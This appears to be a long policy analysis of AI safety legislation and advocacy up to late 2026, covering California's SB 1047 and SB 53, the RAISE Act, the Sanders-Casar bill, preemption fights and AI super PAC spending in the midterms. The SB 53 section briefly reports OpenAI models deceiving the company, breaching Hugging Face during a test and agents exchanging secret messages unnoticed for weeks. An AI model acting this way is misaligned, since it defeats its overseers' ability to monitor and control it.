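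Electoral ambition may help explain which politicians acted. Fortune reports that possible candidates for president in 2028 rushed out plans for AI. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulation, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight. Trump, who cannot run again, held out. But Moore and Newsom are Democrats, whose supporters are keener on slowing AI down than Trump's are, so party could explain the difference just as well. A better test would compare politicians of the same party who face close elections with those who do not.

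### ControlAI and the British proposal

In a long campaign aimed at British politicians, ControlAI briefed lawmakers and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. The statement opens with the one-sentence extinction warning of 2023, which was still useful to lobbyists more than two years after most people had stopped searching for the subject.

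On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published his argument that AI could be near a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

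The order of events is consistent with ControlAI having had some influence, and Burnham's reasons resemble the group's. But they also resemble the reasons given much more recently by Coxon, by Amodei and in the July letter. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. ControlAI's briefings might explain why British politicians had such proposals ready, as Kingdon would expect when a policy window opens. To show this, a researcher would have to find out whether ControlAI had briefed those two politicians, and whether lawmakers it had not met reacted more slowly. Even if they did, the difference might not be due to the briefings, because politicians who agree to a briefing on AI are probably already more interested in the subject.

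Burnham's proposal is evidence against the campaign having had much influence. ControlAI's statement asked for binding British rules, which Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto, before most of these briefings took place. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first and a dedicated AI bill later. Campaigners may have helped to put loss of control over AI on his agenda without getting the law they wanted. An international compact would do more to reduce the pressure to race than a British law could, since few frontier developers are British, but only if it contains limits that countries can verify.

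### Hype, sincerity and self-interest

Critics have long suspected that warnings of catastrophe are a kind of advertising, since they imply that the product is very powerful. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

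Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. Hubinger still works there, but Newton notes that Hubinger was already giving similar warnings in 2022, before the company had a chatbot to sell. The chief executives are harder to judge. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is an expensive decision if that was the real reason.

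Giving up shares shows that someone believes a warning, but the warning can still be wrong. Lambert believes that Coxon acted in good faith, but thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is too low to be worth discussing. He thinks that employees of the leading laboratories live among people who reinforce each other's beliefs, and that they overestimate how quickly AI can improve itself.

The charge of regulatory capture is about who gains from the proposed remedy, so it has some merit even if every warning is true. A safety test that costs $20 million takes 0.1 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking of companies, which would benefit the leader. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which is consistent with a rival expecting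 to lose from one, but he is also more optimistic about AI in general.

Some of the support for restraint is hard to explain as regulatory capture. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop their employers' most advanced work and threaten some violators with up to 20 years in prison. The executives' proposals are easier to suspect, but legislators could amend them to exempt small developers from the tests and to require evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

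## Campaigns for and against AI laws

When legislators amend AI safety bills, they usually weaken them. In 2024 California's legislature removed several of the stricter provisions from a bill that most voters supported, then passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Other popular bills never reach a vote. Even after a state bill becomes law, the federal government can preempt it, which means stopping states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

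| Measure | Main provision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers must test their largest models, and the state can sue over serious harm | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Federal moratorium | States may not regulate AI for ten years | Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026, without the audits in earlier drafts |
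| RAISE Act, New York | Similar disclosure, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027, with smaller fines than legislators first passed |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large developers must have annual independent audits | Governor signed it in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| Sanders-Casar bill, US Congress | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a federal agency can license it | Sponsors unveiled it in September 2026; it faces long odds |

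### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and test whether their models could cause disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. As The American Prospect explained in August 2024, the state could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practices, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

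Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. They were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and a large service workers' union also backed it. OpenAI, Google and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it.

Both sides used polls. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found that 28 per cent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result. In the question about the bill, Rosenblatt warned respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats", although few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. In the previous question,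 Rosenblatt had suggested that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, when the state had about 18 million jobs. Polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wanted the bill to pass, found support of between 59 and 70 per cent that summer.

The best estimate of voter support for SB1047 comes from a poll that AIPI designed with Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill. They agreed on a question that gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent of 1,018 likely voters were in favour and 25 per cent were against.

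The same poll casts doubt on whether famous supporters help a bill. When respondents heard who was on each side, including Hinton and Musk for the bill and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, 48 per cent sided with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics, leaving the bill with a lead of 15 points, down from 37. Support fell by 18 points among Democrats but only 6 among Republicans, perhaps because many Democrats trusted Pelosi and disliked Musk. The question also repeated the claim that the bill would hurt startups, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

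Wiener had already made concessions, which Nathan Calvin lists on behalf of one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory office and the threat of perjury charges, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would no longer have to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, only take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. After these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

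OpenAI (2024) argued in its letter to Wiener that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China, while a state law would drive engineers and companies out of California. The bill passed the legislature easily, so its opponents concentrated on Governor Gavin Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hired lobbyists with ties to him, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill.

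Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on empirical evidence. He did not mention China there, but *It's Round 2 in California* quotes him saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness."

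His objection about large models was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a bill that also covered only large models. Worries about California's industry fit both decisions better, since the second bill required much less of companies.

### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. They included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that their report mostly matched the policies Newsom had rejected, but had no serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the report and left liability out.

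SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes legislators made to an AI bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold from the public their assessments of models used only internally. This is unusually direct evidence that industry shaped a law, because the committee recorded the reason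 for the changes at the time.

Companies objected much less publicly than in 2024. Transformer reports that they took their complaints mostly to Wiener's office rather than to the newspapers. OpenAI did write to Newsom, however. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) warned that rules burdening American companies would benefit their Chinese competitors, and asked Newsom to imagine such rules holding back California's aerospace firms during the Space Race. He wanted the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. The final law moved slightly in this direction by allowing companies to meet its incident-reporting duty through suitable federal rules.

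Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after legislators had removed its audit requirements. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that the bill could go further but that the tests in SB 1047 might quickly have become outdated. OpenAI and Meta did not champion SB 53 but mildly welcomed it after Newsom signed it. Trade groups whose members include some of these companies had still asked for a veto, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

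In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom gave two main reasons for signing, the experts' report and the absence of national rules. He had also been more involved in drafting this bill than the one he vetoed in 2024. After that veto, Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms had come too late for changes (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). In 2025, Wiener thanked Newsom for helping to refine the text.

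### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined them up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. She presented the two laws as a common standard while the federal government lagged behind.

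New York kept one stricter rule, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out this difference while both bills were still pending. Faster reporting gives officials more time to warn other developers, but the rule doesn't require a company to stop what it is doing.

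Illinois went further than either state. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from 2028 the law requires large developers to have qualified outsiders audit how they assess catastrophic risks every year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) contrasts this law with SB 813, which California passed that September. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that evaluate AI systems, but no company has to use one.

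In a Quinnipiac survey, 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Such support can hardly explain why Illinois required audits a year after California had dropped them. California's SB 53 may have made audits seem a smaller step, because the largest developers already had to publish frameworks that an auditor could examine.

### Whether advocacy won the state laws

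The two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, make a fairly good comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and shared two sponsoring groups. SB 1047 had the louder campaign and more famous supporters but failed, so public pressure alone cannot explain why SB 53 succeeded.

Company consent explains more of why SB 53 became law. The bill had no liability provision, and it mostly required large developers to publish safety policies that they already shared, though inconsistently. But Newsom signed it even though trade groups opposed it, so industry as a whole did not have a veto. He may have needed to know only that the biggest companies would not fight him.

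Expert drafting also helped. The report, from experts Newsom had chosen, gave him a reason to approve much of what he had rejected. It explains his signature better than it explains the final text, because the experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach and legislators then removed the audits that would have provided verification.

The campaign for SB 1047 may still have made the later law possible. Newsom had to explain why he was vetoing a popular bill, and in doing so he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". That public statement would have made a second veto harder to defend. Transformer also suggested that he might want to look tough on technology companies if he ran for president. If this is right, the campaign helped win a promise to act, while private bargaining determined how far the law went.

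Determined legislators seem to have mattered too. Americans across the country tell pollsters that they want stricter rules, but only a few states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Wiener introduced a new bill within months of losing, and Assemblyman Alex Bores pursued the RAISE Act in New York despite the industry's opposition. Both could cite public opinion in support of their bills. New York adopted much of California's approach and Illinois built on a similar one, so the three laws are not independent victories.

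### Which provisions reduce race pressure

A law can make AI safer without reducing the pressure on developers to race. For instance, if a developer must report an accident, others can learn from it, but the developer still gains customers by releasing its next model first.

Compulsory disclosure has a modest effect on the race. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* quotes Anthropic's argument that as models become more capable, competition could tempt companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 prevents large developers from saving time or money by publishing nothing, but it does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. A company can adopt a weak framework, or weaken a strong one if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The retreat from promises to pause, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described, would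 therefore remain legal. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may even encourage them to promise less.

The fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so it would profit from breaking its framework if that brought a successful release forward by even a day. Bad publicity may deter companies more, and so may lawsuits, in which a jury could compare what a company did with what it had published.

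SB 53's reporting rules have gaps that matter for the accidents of 2026. According to the committee's analysis, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the breach of Hugging Face did not qualify, because it began during a test and injured nobody. Officials could reply that the models had deceived the company. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

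Audits can do more, because they let companies check on each other indirectly. A developer that trusts its rival's auditor has less reason to fear that it will lose customers by working carefully. This works only if auditors apply a demanding common standard, rather than checking whether each company followed its own framework.

Liability of the kind in SB 1047 would have directly changed companies' financial incentives. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. If the company would owe $10 billion in damages, the precaution saves it an expected $100 million, so it is worth buying even if rivals do not. Without liability, the company loses $50 million and the benefits go mostly to other people. Liability works less well against disasters so large that the company could not pay the damages.

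A licence makes every developer wait for approval, so none can win customers by skipping the checks. But if the licence covers only release, companies will still hurry to finish training so they can apply first. A pause on training removes that incentive for as long as it lasts. Neither a licence nor a pause restricts a Chinese company that doesn't sell its models in the United States, so the argument about competition with China is much stronger against these measures than against disclosure.

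Companies therefore fight hardest against the provisions that would do most to slow the AI race. So far they have kept liability out of California's law and helped keep mandatory pauses out of all three state laws.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar directly attempts to stop the AI race. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused them of racing instead.

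*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes how the bill would work. A pause would begin at once for systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the amount in SB 53. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, so they could not race to finish training.

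The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some companies' current models arguably do that already. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but opponents could use this broad definition to argue that the bill would ban useful products.

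Opponents of the bill also cited competition with China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage because China would not stop when the United States did (*Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026)). In the week the sponsors unveiled the full text, President Trump again described AI as a race with China, Roll Call reports.

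The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on getting one. In the two-state game, this means holding back whatever the rival does, which makes sense only for people who consider a mutual race worse than falling behind. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a domestic pause without an agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, though sympathetic, also wanted "a more measured approach" while praising the sponsors. Its chief executive had earlier called for a verifiable deal with China. The sponsors might win more support for a pause that continued only while China observed matching limits, but negotiating those limits could take longer than they think is safe.

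A survey found 68 per cent support for the bill, but Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Preemption after the 2025 vote

Opponents of state AI laws can try to persuade Congress to override them all instead of fighting each bill separately. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones, as the Washington Post article *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* warned. Senator Ted Cruz took up the idea in the Senate.

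Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws relied heavily on the argument that it would help the United States compete with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to a House committee that a moratorium would give American innovators time to invest and compete. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, replied that such claims rested on weak evidence and that even modest state rules might become unenforceable. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected.

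The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once defeat was certain. The turning point came when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise with him because she feared it would override laws protecting children and musicians. Popular opposition probably helped defeat the moratorium, but governors and attorneys general had a reason to defend their states' powers whatever voters thought of AI. ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the vote a setback in a global race. Many senators accepted that argument, but it had not saved the moratorium.

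President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on judges, financial pressure and eventually Congress.

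By June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) discusses reports of a deal in which Congress would override state AI laws and pass federal bills on children's online safety and digital copies of performers. ITIF wanted Congress to override the state laws but thought linking these issues could make them all fail.

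Such a deal would be awkward for campaigners who follow Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with everyday harms. A coalition built on concern about children or jobs might gladly accept it and give up the rules for frontier developers in exchange. New York was still registering large developers under the RAISE Act in November 2026, so federal action had not displaced that law by then.

### The June 2026 order

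In June 2026, while his officials were trying to weaken state laws, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Its text ruled out any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

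Security officials are a more likely cause of the order than public pressure. Officials were already alarmed by Mythos's hacking ability before the order, but polls show no clear rise in public concern in that period. The Hugging Face breach, the July employee letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation all came after the order.

The administration's secrecy fits the same explanation. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A president trying to reassure worried voters would presumably want them to know what he had done. A political motive remains possible, because the president might still have expected the issue to grow more important before the midterm elections.

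Giving officials early access to models could speed up the AI race as well as slow it. Officials who test a model for dangerous hacking abilities learn how useful those abilities might be to their own side, and Pete Hegseth had already asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. A short wait that applied to every American developer would reduce the advantage of rushing a release, but under a voluntary framework each company has to trust that its competitors will wait too.

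## Elections and industry money

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the first large test of whether the issue of AI affects how people vote. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. On the same day, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, and almost always voted against the data centres.

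### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the group's main funders. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

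Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may have little effect if Anthropic's gift frees other donors' money for election spending.

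Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. They follow the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to reward allies in either party and punish candidates who favoured strict rules.

### The race for New York's 12th District

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th District. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

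Some people see the race as a deterrent, because state legislators who consider sponsoring an AI law now know that the industry may spend millions to defeat them. The fear of such spending can discourage them even if the money did not cause Bores's defeat. Leading the Future finished the year with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

Bores sees the spending as publicity. It "really served to elevate the issue of AI", he said in an interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The campaigner Nathan Calvin went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), arguing that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. He also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Bores lost, so he and his allies have obvious reasons to prefer this account.

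The result supports neither reading very well. Bores had more network money behind him than against him, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Politicians' later actions are better evidence. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate that June. Several possible presidential candidates published plans for AI in September. The threat evidently did not silence everyone, but there is no record of the bills that legislators may have been too frightened to introduce.

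The industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But spending in safe seats is also a cheap way to please future members of Congress, so the groups may have avoided close races partly for strategic reasons.

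### Nine losses in twelve

The morning after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called, with four more undecided. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one side. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the candidate crypto backed in Michigan's 4th District has since lost. The Republican whom Leading the Future backed in Montana's 1st District has also conceded. That makes 11 losses in 14 races, excluding those in California and Arizona.

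Going by White's figures for each race, most of the losing money came from crypto groups, which supplied about $69 million of the money behind the first nine losers, compared with about $7 million from AI groups. Crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. AI groups had money behind six of the nine losers. The boundary between the two industries is also blurred, because a crypto billionaire, Chris Larsen, funds a super PAC that works mainly for AI regulation.

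All nine losers were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress. The table, based on figures from Sataua and White, shows how successful AI money was in seven close races. Some of the money went into primaries. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation.

| Race | Group | AI rules it wants | Party it helped | Amount | Result |
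|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group | Lighter | Republican | $4.8m | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Lighter | Republican | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Lighter | Republican | $509,000 | Lost |
| | Guardrails Alliance | Stricter | Democrat | $612,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Lighter | Democrat | $260,000 | Won |
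| | Public First | Stricter | Republican | $857,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Stricter | Democrat | $600,000 | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Stricter | Republican | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Stricter | Republican | $274,000 | Won |

The Democrats in the table won all three times, while the Republicans won once in six. Groups that wanted stricter rules did better than their opponents (three wins in five against one in four), but party predicts the results more accurately. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation backed the winner because it had picked the Democrat.

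A national swing also makes a long run of losses much less surprising. If 12 races were independent coin tosses, a group backing one candidate in each would have about a 7 per cent chance of backing nine or more losers. If it backed a Republican in all 12, and the swing left each with a 25 per cent chance of winning, that chance would be about 65 per cent, whatever voters thought of AI.

Voters had many other reasons to turn against Republicans. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Gioino's *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) describes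 a September poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI.

Crypto groups' record in the primaries is further evidence that party mattered more than the source of the money. Primary voters choose between members of the same party, so a national swing cannot decide the result. By White's figures, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent in competitive primaries and runoffs went to the winning side. If voters had been determined to reject candidates backed by technology money, crypto groups should have done worse in these races too.

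Many voters may not have known that a technology company was involved. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that crypto's advertisements do not try to persuade anyone that crypto is important. A voter who ignores an attack on a candidate over some other issue has expressed no view of the sponsor's industry. One advertisement in Kansas did promote AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The candidate it supported lost, but the AI group behind it spent only $81,000 on the race.

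The strongest evidence that voters opposed AI industry money comes from South Carolina's Senate race, where Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas that night, so she might have won without the nickname. Researchers could check whether Republicans who took AI money lost more support than Republicans in similar seats who did not.

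### What voters said about AI

Exit poll questions about AI were mostly about data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. About 90 per cent said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. In a pre-election TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, 3 per cent named data centres as the most important issue in their vote. An October NBC poll with no such sponsor also found 3 per cent.

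An experiment inside the TrueDot survey helps to explain the gap between 56 and 3 per cent. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless a pollster makes it easy to say it did not. The pollster asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In this half, only 33 per cent reported any influence.

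CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows why strong opinions may not change how people vote. In its exit poll, 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

Candidates and their supporters spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, according to data from the advertising tracker AdImpact cited by Climate Power, a campaign group. That was nearly four times AI super PACs' total spending, and Democrats accounted for $234 million of it. The group also cites an exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, up from no advantage in August (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

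Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) nevertheless reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to advertise on it. Neither the advertising figures nor the exit polls can show how many votes the issue changed.

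### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes provide much clearer evidence, because people were voting directly on whether to restrict data centres. Lundry tracked 47 local measures, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes.

In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents forced a referendum by petition and overturned the decision with about 80 per cent of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. In Independence, Missouri, the council approved a data centre by five votes to four and gave its developer tax rebates. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026) reports that voters removed two of the five supporters in primaries, then recalled a third with 68 per cent of the vote.

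In both places, most of the eight links from message to rule held within months. Residents could see the project, name the officials responsible, and either reverse the decision or replace those officials without waiting for Congress. Opinion on data centres had also moved fast. The same article cites Politico polls in which Americans supported a data centre near their home by nine points in January and opposed one by 17 in July. The share who thought AI itself was moving too fast barely changed between February and September.

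### From power bills to frontier developers

This opposition could carry over to rules for frontier developers if voters saw data centres as part of a reckless race, and some may. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But when TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harms from AI.

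People also object most to data centres close to home. In a New Jersey poll that Lundry cites, voters split 40 to 40 per cent on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. A company can satisfy such voters by building elsewhere or paying for its own power. Climate Power's demands to the new Congress are similar. It wants technology companies to pay for the grid, use new clean energy and give communities a say, and none of these three principles concerns the AI models the companies train.

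Campaigners may also find it harder to win votes for procedural rules than for direct limits on data centres. The restrictive side averaged 81 per cent where the ballot simply asked whether people wanted data centres, but 51 per cent on five measures that set out a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, without mentioning data centres. Most rules for frontier developers are also procedural, such as requirements to publish a framework, report an incident or hire an auditor. Five measures in small places are weak evidence, and a state AI law would at least name AI, but a measure requiring audits is unlikely to win 80 per cent of the vote.

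Local bans on data centres could still slow the AI race by making computing power scarcer. But they would affect careful and careless companies alike, and some construction would move to other states or countries. Scarcer computing power could also raise the cost of large safety tests, which outside testers already struggle to afford. A legislator who won by opposing data centres might be open to stronger measures. The first real sign of this would be such legislators sponsoring frontier-AI bills in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

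### Who can afford to keep going

Companies can still lobby officials when the candidates they back lose. Stone (2024), in *The Public Doesn’t Care About Your Tech Policy, And That’s A Problem*, reports that 158 organisations lobbied Congress on AI in 2022 and 462 in 2024, so any one campaign group now competes with far more organisations for the same officials' time. The count can include universities, unions and safety groups as well as companies, and it doesn't measure how much each spent.

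The side that wants regulation sometimes spends more in elections, as when Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in Bores's race. But much of Public First's backing comes from Anthropic and its executives, so the contest was largely between AI companies that want different rules. Anthropic could also withdraw its support if campaigners began to demand limits it opposes, such as a pause.

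Groups with weaker ties to the companies have less to spend. Leading the Future had $20 million left after the election, more than 30 times what the Guardrails Alliance spent in North Carolina. Published totals may also miss some industry money. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

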